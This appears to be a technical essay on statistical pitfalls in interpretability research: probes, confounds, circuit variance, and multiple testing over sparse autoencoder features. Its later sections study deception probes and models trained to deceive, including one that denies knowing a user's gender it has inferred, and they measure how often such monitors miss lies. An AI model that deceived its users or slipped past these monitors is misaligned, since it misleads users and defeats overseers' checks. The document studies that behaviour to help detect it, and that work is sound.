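A grouped split controls the probe's training data but not the network's. Networks trained on large collections of web pages have probably been trained on many public film reviews, some of them next to a star rating. If a researcher probes such a network on those reviews, the held-out text, and sometimes its label, was already in the network's training data, even though the probe was not trained on it.

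If the network saw the reviews and their ratings during training, high probe accuracy still shows that sentiment can be decoded from its activations on those reviews. It does not show that the network works out sentiment from the words, because the activations may reflect a remembered rating, and it is a poor guide to accuracy on reviews the network has never read. The baselines do not separate these explanations, since a probe trained on shuffled labels would do worse whether the network had remembered the ratings or computed the sentiment. The trained network would also beat a network with random weights in both cases, because the random network remembers nothing. That result would show that the trained network had learned something, but perhaps only about those reviews.

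If the network's training data included the text but not the label, there is less to worry about, unless one class is more familiar to the network than the other. True statements about cities, for example, are more likely to occur in training text than false ones a researcher made up, so a probe might separate them by familiarity alone.

When a claim is about what the network has remembered, overlap between its training data and the test data is not a flaw. A probe could not recover the coordinates of Paris from Pythia if Pythia had not been trained on text about Paris. *IRC-Bench* (2026), a test in which models identify an entity from a recollection that does not name it, makes the same distinction. It does not count earlier training on text about the answer as a leak for models that simply answer the prompt, because "entity knowledge is the task itself". For models trained further on the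 benchmark, it keeps every test answer out of that training.

Exposure also varies in degree. Tong and colleagues invented pairs of people, continued training the last four layers of three language models on facts about them, and varied how often one of the facts appeared. The more often it appeared, the more the models later favoured the person it belonged to. On the study's scale, the preference rose from 0.01 to 0.56 in one model but only from 0.00 to 0.06 in another. Invented people are also useful because no network can have been trained on text about them before the experiment. Reviews written after the network's training ended are likewise new to it, though their topics and style may differ from those of older reviews.

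### More text or more networks?

To group the data, researchers must also decide what the result should generalise to. Anglin advises them to ask whether their texts are a sample or all the texts that the classifier will ever process. If they are all the texts, it may be legitimate for the classifier to learn the quirks of particular writers. Interpreting a network can require grouping even when the data are complete. He et al. probed the entire vocabulary, so there were no unseen tokens to generalise to, but they still needed to group the variants of "dog" because they were making a claim about categories of words.

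Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set, and treats the model as fixed. This suits a claim such as "sentiment is decodable from BERT's activations for film reviews", where the reviews are the sample and the researcher can examine BERT completely. BERT gives the same activations every time it processes the same review, whereas repeated scans of the same brain vary because of noise. A claim about one network can be worth making because thousands of people may run identical copies of it.

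"Language models learn to encode sentiment" is a claim about more networks than the one tested. Training starts from random weights and presents the text in a random order, so a second BERT trained on the same text would end up with different weights. The unit for this claim is therefore a training run, and a researcher who tests only the released BERT has a sample of one, however many reviews they collect. Adding GPT-2 and Pythia increases the number of networks, but the networks are still not a random sample of language models.

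### What a t-test on people's accuracies tests

In neuroimaging, the sampling unit is usually a person. Researchers who decode pictures from brain activity commonly fit a separate classifier for each person and use a t-test to check whether average accuracy exceeds 50%. The test resembles the one on the difference $D$ between responses to faces and houses, and researchers interpret it the same way, as evidence of an effect typical of people in general.

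Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argue that rejecting the null hypothesis of 50% average accuracy shows only that some people's brain activity carries information about the picture. A person's true accuracy, meaning the accuracy without estimation error, cannot be below 50%, because a brain region either carries this information or carries none. The average can therefore equal 50% only if everybody is at 50%. $D$, however, can be positive in some people and negative in others, so its average can be zero even though individuals differ.

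Suppose the true accuracy is 60% in a fifth of the population and 50% in everyone else. A researcher who tests 100 people on 400 pictures each can expect an average accuracy of 52% and a $t$ of about 4.2, although the region carries no information in four people out of five. In simulations, Allefeld and colleagues found that the t-test on accuracies became significant more easily as people's responses varied more, while an ordinary t-test on $D$ became significant less easily.

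Measured accuracies can fall below 50%, sometimes consistently, even though the amount of information can't be less than zero. Allefeld and colleagues attribute this to estimation error or to systematic differences between training and test data, as with the paired examples that led to a probe accuracy of 24%.

They propose estimating prevalence instead, the share of the population in which the effect exists. Their method uses the lowest accuracy among the $N$ people tested. Let $p$ be the probability that a person without the effect would score at least that high. If the prevalence is $\gamma$, the probability that all $N$ people score that high is at most

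$$[(1-\gamma)\,p + \gamma]^N,$$

because people with the effect reach the score with a probability of at most 1. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $\gamma$ gives the largest prevalence that the data rule out:

$$\gamma_0 = \frac{0.05^{1/N} - p}{1 - p}.$$

The researcher can then say with 95% confidence that the prevalence is above $\gamma_0$. Even if $p$ is practically zero, $\gamma_0$ cannot exceed $0.05^{1/N}$, or 0.78 for 12 people. When Allefeld and colleagues analyzed data from 12 people looking at pictures of four kinds of object, the limited number of permutations lowered this maximum to 0.70. About half of the voxels with a significant effect reached it. Allefeld and colleagues suggest calling an effect typical if more than half of the population has it.

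The formula also applies to networks. For a single network, $N$ is 1 and $\gamma_0$ is at most 0.05, so a result from one network drawn at random can show only that more than 5% of such networks have the property, no matter how clear the result is or how many reviews it is based on. If five independently trained networks all had the property, each with a p-value of 0.01 or less, $\gamma_0$ would be about 0.54, which is enough to conclude that most such networks have it.

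This calculation applies to the claim that a concept is decodable. The claim that training made the concept easier to decode depends instead on the trained network's accuracy minus a random network's. That difference can be negative, so Allefeld and colleagues' objection does not apply, and an ordinary t-test across training runs would test whether training helps on average.

### Would the same analysis give the same answer again?

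Some of the best measurements of how much interpretability results vary come from work on circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that is supposed to produce one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Researchers score each connection by how much interfering with it changes the output, average its scores over many prompts, and keep the connections with the highest averages.

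Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this on 100 datasets, each drawn at random with replacement from the original prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 over their models and tasks, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable, which is higher than their own average.

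Choices of method mattered even more. In one Llama model, changing how Méloux and colleagues combined the scores and intervened on the connections left an overlap of only 0.09 with the most representative circuit. Some of the variation may come from small samples and approximate scores, so they do not conclude that no correct circuit exists.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, provide evidence that some of the variation between circuits comes from the scoring method. When they repeated the analysis on separate sets of 1,000 prompts, their improved method found circuits that overlapped at least as much as before, and often more. Differences between templates remained, however. In GPT-2 small, the templates for the "is" or "are" task fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost nothing with those for the other. A thousand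 prompts from a handful of templates are therefore closer to a sample of a handful than to a sample of a thousand, and an average over all of them may describe a circuit that the network never uses as a whole. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be infeasible, because nobody can try every template. Researchers can at least hold out whole templates to test how far a circuit generalises.

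A result that is stable across random seeds can still change with the fitting settings. To follow how Pythia's output weights develop during training, He and colleagues fitted sparse dictionaries of features to them. In five fits to one small model that differed only in their random seed, the share of features that persisted throughout training was always between 0.5% and 0.9%. When they penalised active features more heavily, the share rose to 83%, so they treat these shares as qualitative. Their main finding, an early period in which the weights reorganise, was much more stable, and 20 of 21 fits placed it in the same stretch of training.

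In all these comparisons the network stayed the same while the prompts, the settings or the dictionary changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts variation across seeds and datasets as estimation error, which standard statistical practice can handle, but estimating variation between training runs requires several runs. He and colleagues also trained four small networks themselves, to test whether a higher learning rate for the output weights makes those weights develop earlier. It did, but they trained each network only once, so they could not compare the effect with the ordinary difference between two runs with the same settings.

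## Can a probe predict well for the wrong reason?

Held-out data keep overfitting from inflating a probe's accuracy, and grouped splits keep related items from doing so. Neither helps if another property accompanies the concept throughout the data. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) defines a confound as a variable that is encoded in the data and correlates with what the researcher wants to decode, but is not of primary interest. Its example is decoding a person's sex from a brain scan. Men's brains are about 15% larger on average, so a classifier can do well using size alone. Size is a confound if the researcher wants to learn about local differences in anatomy, but not if the researcher is studying brain size.

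Concepts in text often occur together, and truth is especially hard to separate from the others. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that researchers training a truth probe choose uncontroversial statements because they need labels they are sure of. Among such statements, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "commonly believed", "easy to verify online" and "written in the style of Wikipedia". A probe that detected any of these properties would score about as well as one that detected truth.

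### A probe that reads only familiarity

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences, half of them true. Some have familiar subjects, which appeared often in the network's training data, and the rest have obscure ones. There are 450 true sentences about familiar subjects, 450 false sentences about obscure subjects, and 50 of each of the other two combinations. A probe that detects familiarity perfectly, and nothing else, will label 90% of held-out sentences correctly. This is an accurate estimate of how well the probe would do on new sentences from the same source.

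The probe also passes a permutation test. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with familiarity as well as with truth, so accuracy in the shuffled runs averages about 50% and never comes near 90%. The test correctly rejects the null hypothesis that labels and activations are unrelated, because they are related through familiarity. A comparison with random networks might not reveal the problem either, since a network learns from its training text which subjects are familiar.

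The researcher then tests the same probe on 1,000 new sentences, 250 for each combination of truth and familiarity. It is right about the 500 where the two agree and wrong about the 500 where they don't, so its accuracy is 50%. Collecting more sentences from the original source wouldn't have revealed this problem. With 100,000 of them, the 95% confidence interval around the 90% accuracy would shrink to about ±0.2 percentage points, but accuracy on the balanced sentences would still be 50%.

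A real probe may have access to both properties. Suppose another number in the activations carries truth imperfectly, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.84 for true sentences and −0.84 for false ones, whether or not the subject is familiar. A probe using only this number would be right 80% of the time on any mixture of sentences. But the probe that predicts best on the original data uses familiarity too. A familiar subject makes a sentence nine times as likely to be true as false, which adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to the log-odds, and an obscure subject subtracts the same amount. A reading of $x$ on the truth number adds $1.68x$. The probe therefore calls a sentence true when

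$$1.68x \pm 2.2 > 0.$$

It is right about 98% of the sentences where truth and familiarity agree and only 32% of those where they disagree.

| What the probe uses | Accuracy when they agree in 90% of sentences | In 50% | In 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity only | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| The truth number only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The best combination for the original data | 92% | 65% | 39% |

A researcher who chooses between these probes by held-out accuracy will choose the one in the last row, even though the probe that ignores familiarity does much better on balanced data. More data would make that choice even more likely.

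If she has measured familiarity, she can repair the permutation test by shuffling labels only among equally familiar sentences, which preserves the link between labels and familiarity. A probe that uses only familiarity then scores 90% with shuffled labels too, so its score with the real labels is not significant. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* offers two tests of this general kind, neither of which requires refitting the model. The first tests the null hypothesis that the confound does not bias the model's predictions, and the second tests the null hypothesis that the confound fully accounts for them.

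### Removing the confound, or testing without it

Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, give a real case that resembles the familiarity probe. They predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from the brain scans of people aged 18 to 88. The average error was 4.10 points, compared with 6.05 when they shuffled the scores. But fluid intelligence declines with age (the correlation in this sample was −0.67), and a model given only each person's age did slightly better than the one given the scans, with an average error of 4.03.

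They then tested the scan-based model on people chosen so that age and intelligence were almost unrelated. The error was 4.31, against 4.60 for shuffled scores, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.06). The same procedure gave the opposite result when they predicted age, with head movement as the confound. The error rose only from 6.17 to 6.49 years, far below the 15.21 for shuffled ages. So a confound can be present without the model depending on it.

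Balancing the data at the outset is better, and this is easier with text than with brain data. A researcher can write true sentences about obscure villages and false ones about Paris, though she could not create older people with high test scores. If she balances by discarding items instead, only 200 of the 1,000 sentences remain. Snoek and colleagues found in simulations that discarding items this way also inflates accuracy, because it tends to remove the ones that are hard to classify. *Confounds in neuroimaging* notes that it also narrows the range of cases the model is trained on.

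Another remedy is to subtract the confound from the activations. If $X$ is the table of activations and $z$ the confound, a regression on the training data estimates how much each number in the activations changes with $z$. These estimates, $\hat{w}$, are then used to compute

$$X_{\text{clean}} = X - z\hat{w}$$

for both the training and the test data. Snoek and colleagues found that estimating $\hat{w}$ from the whole dataset biased accuracy downward, sometimes to significantly below chance, and that estimating it within each training fold removed the bias. They concluded that only the fold-by-fold version controls properly for confounds. Chyzhyk and colleagues also recommend estimating $\hat{w}$ on training data only, but their results are less reassuring. When they removed head movement this way before predicting the ages of 9,302 people, the error was 8.23 years, worse than the 7.12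 for shuffled ages. They suspect that the procedure removed variation that age and movement shared.

The familiarity example shows how this can happen. Because truth and familiarity agree so often, the truth number is on average higher for familiar subjects, and the regression subtracts that difference. This also removes most of the truth signal from the 90% of sentences where the two agree. A probe on what remains of the truth number is right about 60% of sentences of the original kind, compared with 80% before the subtraction.

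Subtracting a confound from the features can also add information about it. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, shuffled the features in a banking dataset so that they no longer predicted whether a customer would take up an offer. A decision tree then scored an AUROC of 0.48, close to chance. When they regressed out a "confound" that was deliberately identical to the label, the score rose to 0.99, because the subtraction had left minute differences in the features that revealed the label. This happened with nonlinear classifiers but not with logistic regression. The danger is smaller in interpretability because most probes are linear, but some well-known truth probes are nonlinear.

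Testing on data where the correlation is broken or reversed avoids these difficulties, because the researcher changes only the test set. But it requires enough cases where the two properties disagree. If truth and familiarity agreed in 99% of the sentences, they would disagree in only 10 of every 1,000. The test also checks only for confounds that someone has thought of. And failing it does not show that a truth signal is absent, because the probe may have ignored a usable one, like the best combination in the table.

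### The first truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of OPT, a language model from Meta. Their 6,084 statements covered six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. To check that the probes had found something general, they trained them on five topics and tested them on the sixth, with fairly impressive results.

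Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had never been trained on scientific facts classified about 81–83% of them correctly, depending on the layer, but only about 37–41% of their negations. Probes that detected only whether the words in a statement belonged together, ignoring "doesn't", would have classified roughly 18% of the negations correctly, and probes that detected truth would have classified about 82% correctly. The actual figures lie between the two. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%. Accuracy on the negations was this low even though Levinstein and Herrmann kept the best of ten probes each time.

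Holding out a topic had not exposed the problem because every topic had the same confound. Almost none of the original statements contained a negation, so truth was correlated with having "words that belong together", for animals as well as for inventions. Splitting by topic would have this weakness however many topics there were.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

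$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises the probe if the two probabilities do not add up to 1, and the second penalises it if both are close to 0.5. The paper reports accuracies that were often above 80%, but the method was not tested on models that were actively lying.

Truth satisfies both terms of the formula, but so does the absence of negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple statements, the probes minimised the formula but were right 50–57% of the time. At the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for those with one. Burns and colleagues included a normalisation step to hide this difference, but it did not work on these sentences. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) later ran the method from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets and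 found that it did not reliably reach good solutions on all of them.

Other early results were more encouraging. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) recounts that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions that transferred well between their own true/false datasets. Negation became a standard test of whether a probe tracked truth.

### Transfer since 2025

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the outcome of that test depends on the layer. They trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." Held-out performance was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled the negations well,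 although held-out performance was about the same at layer 15 as at layer 5.

They explain the reversal by splitting the variation related to truth into two directions. One separates true from false in the same way for all sentences, and the other reverses for negated sentences. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of that variation and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 they explained equal amounts, and in later layers the general direction explained more. This account is persuasive for Llama-3.1, but it cannot explain the probe failures that Levinstein and Herrmann reported, which occurred in the last nine of LLaMA's 60 layers.

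*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the model matters more than the probe. It trains probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tests them on the negated versions, using Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Poulis and colleagues, transfer was strong for simple logical changes like negation and weaker for sets of harder questions. But the study counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, and a probe that relied largely on a confound could still pass that threshold.

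Probes transfer less well as the task moves away from simple facts. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts did less well on arithmetic and on sentences that require counting, such as one about how many of five cities are in Germany. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that, in three models, probes that predict whether the model's own answer is correct mostly failed to transfer between question-answering datasets. The exceptions were pairs of datasets whose probes relied on some of the same numbers in the activations. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe did poorly on statements generated by a language model, even after training on such statements. The statements Azaria and Mitchell curated may have been easier.

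In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile these results. They built datasets for five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about fiction and ethical judgements, and trained a probe on each using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. These probes transferred well to one another. They then tested the probes in two situations where the true statement differed from the socially expected one. In the first, the model had abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the user had asked for dishonest statements, so a true statement was unexpected. The probes scored about 0.55 on both, little better than guessing. A probe trained on the second situation scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, which is worse than guessing, so it had partly learned to detect the reverse.

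A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that earlier researchers were wrong to treat failed transfer as evidence against a general truth direction, because training on one domain may just not find it. They are right that failed transfer is poor evidence, for the same reason that the best combination in the table could ignore a good truth signal. But success on all the datasets is weaker evidence for a general direction than they suggest. A linear probe with thousands of weights can add up several directions that each work in one domain, and the sum will work in all the domains it was trained on. A harder test would be to leave out each domain in turn, train the probe on the rest, and test it on the one left out.

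They also report that a measure of similarity between two probes predicts transfer almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. For probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and test activations with covariance $\Sigma$, the measure is

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This is just the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. The probe trained on that kind of data is nearly perfect on the test set, so any other probe whose outputs correlate strongly with its own must also do well. The result is a useful check on the geometry, but it doesn't explain why the directions differ.

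### From false statements to deception

To detect deception, a probe has to recognise more than falsehood. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe that tracks only whether statements are true would not be expected to flag them.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead tried to detect the intention to deceive. Their probe compares a model's activations on the same factual statement after instructions to be honest and after instructions to be deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested probes of this kind in Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The generic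 probe averaged 0.689, and it scored 0.374 on a dataset in which models were pressured to contradict facts they knew.

They then wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment and bluffing, and trained a probe with each. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. They describe this figure as a ceiling because they chose each probe by its score on the test data, so it overestimates what a user could expect. On synthetic data, probes matched in advance to a known type of deception often beat the generic one. They advise companies to decide which kind of deception they fear and train a probe for it.

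In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) question whether statements labelled as lies are lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still represents the sky as blue, and they found little evidence of such beliefs in seven existing families of models trained to deceive. So they trained 13 models of their own whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One of these models reasons that its user is a woman, uses feminine forms when translating her sentence into French, and then denies knowing her gender.

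Cooney and colleagues tested two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers, and a second language model that read the written reasoning. When they prompted the corresponding base models to lie, the first three detectors had median balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers) of 0.81–0.85. On the 13 models trained to deceive, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The language model that read the reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this test favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed their deception. In the prompted setting, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. A researcher who extrapolated from that trend to trained deception would have greatly overestimated the first three detectors.

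### A probe as an alarm

A probe that predicts well for the wrong reason can still work as an alarm, just as a smoke detector is useful even though it responds to particles in the air and not to fire. If a company monitors its model with a deception probe that really detects evasive wording, the probe will still catch deceptive answers as long as they are evasively worded in practice. Cooney and colleagues' "weak hope" for lie detectors is that they will contribute to a wider set of auditing tools even if they detect only something correlated with lying. Their "strong hope" is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, which a detector that responds only to a correlate can't do.

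Overall accuracy is a poor score for a probe used as an alarm when the event is rare. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code for setting the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. Suppose a model gives a million responses, 1,000 of them deceptive. If these rates hold, the probe catches 732 of the deceptive responses and flags 9,990 honest ones. Its accuracy is 98.97%, which is lower than the 99.9% accuracy of a probe that never flags anything.

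More useful is the probability that a flagged response is deceptive. If $\pi$ is the share of deceptive responses, $s$ the share of them that the probe catches, and $f$ the share of honest ones it flags, then

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

| Share of responses that are deceptive | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of never flagging | Share of flags that are correct |
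|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 86.1% | 50% | 98.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.7% | 99% | 42.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.97% | 99.9% | 6.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 99.99% | 0.7% |

The probe is the same in every row. Researchers usually test on sets that are about half deceptive, where nearly every flag is correct, but the same probe may produce mostly false alarms in use.

The probe may still be worth running. When one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a reviewer who reads only flagged responses finds a deceptive one in every 15, instead of one in every 1,000. That is useful if catching one deceptive response justifies reading 15, but not if each flag shuts down a customer's account. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the probe could flag at most about 0.07% of honest responses. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this standard would take about 4,100 independent honest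 responses with no false alarms. The near-unlimited supply of text helps here, unlike with the familiarity probe.

The harder condition is that the probe must work on the cases it will be used on. A bank can check a fraud detector against last year's frauds, but nobody has a collection of highly capable models that deceive strategically of their own accord. Cooney and colleagues make this point about both of their hopes. If the cases that matter cannot be sampled, the argument for prediction alone is much weaker, because a user has to judge whether the correlation the probe relies on will persist, and knowing what that correlation is helps them do so.

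### From prediction to function

In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf distinguishes two inferences from brain activity to mental processes. A predictive inference treats the activity as a reliable sign that the process is occurring, as doctors treat a biomarker as a sign of disease. A functional inference also takes the activity to carry out the process. He says a neural signature of deception might predict lies well enough to be used in court without having anything to do with how the brain forms the intention to deceive. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, he complains that many decoding studies draw functional conclusions from evidence that supports only predictive ones.

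He gives several reasons why good prediction is not enough. Classifiers use whatever information helps, including activity that merely accompanies the process, such as the signal from the ventricles in the Pittsburgh competition. One study could decode reward processing from 30% of all voxels. The weights can also be misleading. Suppose one number in an activation is $x_1 = s + 2n$, where $s$ is the signal and $n$ is unrelated noise, and another is $x_2 = n$. The best linear probe computes $x_1 - 2x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly, but its weight on $x_2$, which contains no signal, is twice as large in magnitude as its weight on $x_1$.

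Successful transfer does not establish what a probe detects either. Weiskopf describes an experiment in which a classifier learned to tell leftward from rightward eye movements from activity in part of the parietal lobe. When the classifier was applied unchanged to people doing arithmetic, with addition counted as rightward and subtraction as leftward, it was correct about 55% of the time. The researchers concluded that the region takes part in both activities, but its function could be eye movement, some component of addition, or something more abstract that both involve. Similarly, a truth probe's transfer from cities to ethics rules out many confounds specific to cities, but the probe could still be detecting something other than truth that the two topics share.

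Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, makes a related complaint about machine learning in science generally. Methods that predict well often do so through deliberate simplification, such as setting most weights to zero. Several models may also predict equally well while suggesting incompatible explanations. He adds that researchers can sometimes use a predictive model to explain something, if they account for these trade-offs.

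Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this for truth probes with an analogy. Someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle neither believes them nor acts on them. A truth probe can likewise derive accurate judgements from a model's activations that the model does not use to produce its own answers.

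Some studies of truth directions don't make the leap that Weiskopf describes. Poulis and colleagues define truth in their experiments as agreement with the correct label. Ying and colleagues define truth directions by what can be decoded and leave open whether the model uses them. Weiskopf thinks researchers should still use decoding, but to suggest where to look, so that other experiments, including interventions, can test what the activity does.

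## What changes when thousands of features are searched for a match?

A researcher who fits a probe starts with a concept, labels some reviews, and looks for a direction that predicts the labels. A sparse autoencoder instead produces thousands of directions without any labels, and the researcher then searches them for one that matches a concept, or looks for a concept that describes one of them. With so many candidates, some will match by chance.

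### How a sparse autoencoder makes its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to compress and rebuild another network's activations. It takes an activation $h$, such as the 768 numbers that BERT computes for one token, and turns it into a much longer list $z$ of perhaps 16,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{h} = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_{16{,}000}\, d_{16{,}000},$$

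where each $d_j$ is a direction in the space of activations and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that computes $z$, to make the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

as small as possible. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. A popular variant called TopK drops the second term and simply keeps the largest few values of $z$, for instance 32. Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and it "fires" on a token when $z_j$ is above zero.

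This objective does not measure meaning. Researchers hope that the best way to rebuild the activations under it is to use one direction per concept, since any one passage involves few concepts. This does not always happen. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe dictionaries that split a concept among several features, and others in which a specialised feature sometimes activates in place of a broader one, leaving the broader feature inactive on some texts that contain its concept.

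Researchers commonly label features in two ways. A researcher interested in sentiment can run labelled reviews through the network and pick the feature whose values differ most between positive and negative reviews. A researcher with no concept in mind can collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common.

### The best of 16,000 unrelated features

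Suppose that none of the 16,000 features is related to sentiment. If a researcher tests each one at the 0.05 level, about 800 will still be significant, and she may well report only the best one.

Suppose each feature fires on a random half of 200 reviews. A single feature's agreement with the labels then has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points around 50%. The most extreme of 16,000 independent features will typically be about 4.1 standard deviations from 50%, so it will separate these reviews with about 64% accuracy. Its p-value, calculated as if it had been chosen in advance, would be about 0.00004, but its accuracy on new reviews would be 50%.

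The lucky feature's accuracy falls as the amount of text grows, to about 56% with 1,000 reviews and 50.6% with 100,000. Its p-value stays at about 0.00004 whatever the sample size. A researcher with plenty of text is therefore much less likely to be misled by the accuracy than by the p-value.

Real features usually fire much more rarely than this, which makes a perfect match by chance more likely. If a feature fires on only five of the 200 reviews, there is about a 6% chance that all five belong to the same class. Among 16,000 such features, about 950 would look like perfect detectors of positive or negative reviews. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) had a similar problem with rare features in the dictionaries it trained on Pythia models. The top tokens of the first twelve "most selective" features it found occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for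 its planned experiments.

### Choosing on one half, scoring on the other

One fix is to choose the feature on half of the reviews and test it on the other half. The researcher tests only one hypothesis on the second half, so an ordinary test is valid there without correction, however the 16,000 features are correlated. If she tests 150 features there, she has to correct for 150 tests.

She gets an unbiased score for the feature she chose, but she does not learn whether it was the best one available. If five features track sentiment about equally well, she may choose a different one if she splits the reviews differently. She also learns nothing about the features she did not choose.

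*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses 60% of its text to train the autoencoder, 20% to choose features and 20% to test them, so the test text is not used in training or selection. In one run with 600 features, the chosen features scored 0.46 on the follow-up test, compared with 0.07 for control features that fired about as often. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses the same kind of split on particle-physics data and adds a linear probe on the full activation to show how much a few features miss.

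### Correcting for the number of tests

The other repair is to use all the data for every feature but require stronger evidence. The strength required depends on which kind of error the researcher wants to limit.

The family-wise error rate is the probability that her list contains even one false match. The Bonferroni correction keeps it below 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.05/16,000, or about 0.000003. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false matches in the list. To keep it below $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

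$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and selects the first $k$ features.

Suppose that 100 of the 16,000 features really are related to sentiment, each strongly enough to give a test statistic of 4 on average. The table shows what each rule would select.

| Rule | Related features selected | Unrelated features selected |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 98 | 795 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 0.1 | 69 | 8 |
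| Bonferroni | 25 | almost always 0 |

A list of 69 good features and 8 bad ones is probably more useful than a list of 25 good ones to someone looking for candidates to study further. But the Bonferroni list is safer for publishing a claim about one particular feature, because the false discovery rate describes the whole list rather than any single feature on it.

Bonferroni remains valid however the features are correlated, but it can be stricter than necessary. If the dictionary consisted of ten near-identical versions of each of 1,600 features, Bonferroni would still correct for 16,000 tests. Shuffling the labels many times and recording the best feature's score each time avoids this problem, because the shuffled runs preserve the correlations between features. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and certain kinds of positive correlation. To cover every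 kind of correlation, a researcher with 16,000 features would have to divide $q$ by about 10. Correlation also makes false matches occur in groups, so an average of 10% false matches may mean none in most datasets and a great many in a few.

Neither correction removes weak associations that are real, and by Meehl's argument nearly all 16,000 features would have one. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) sensibly adds two requirements to the significance test. It applies Benjamini–Hochberg to 16,384 features of a protein model with a strict limit of 0.001. Each feature must also fire in at least 5% of the sequences of interest and have a log odds ratio above 1, which means that the odds of firing are at least 2.7 times as high in those sequences as in the comparison set.

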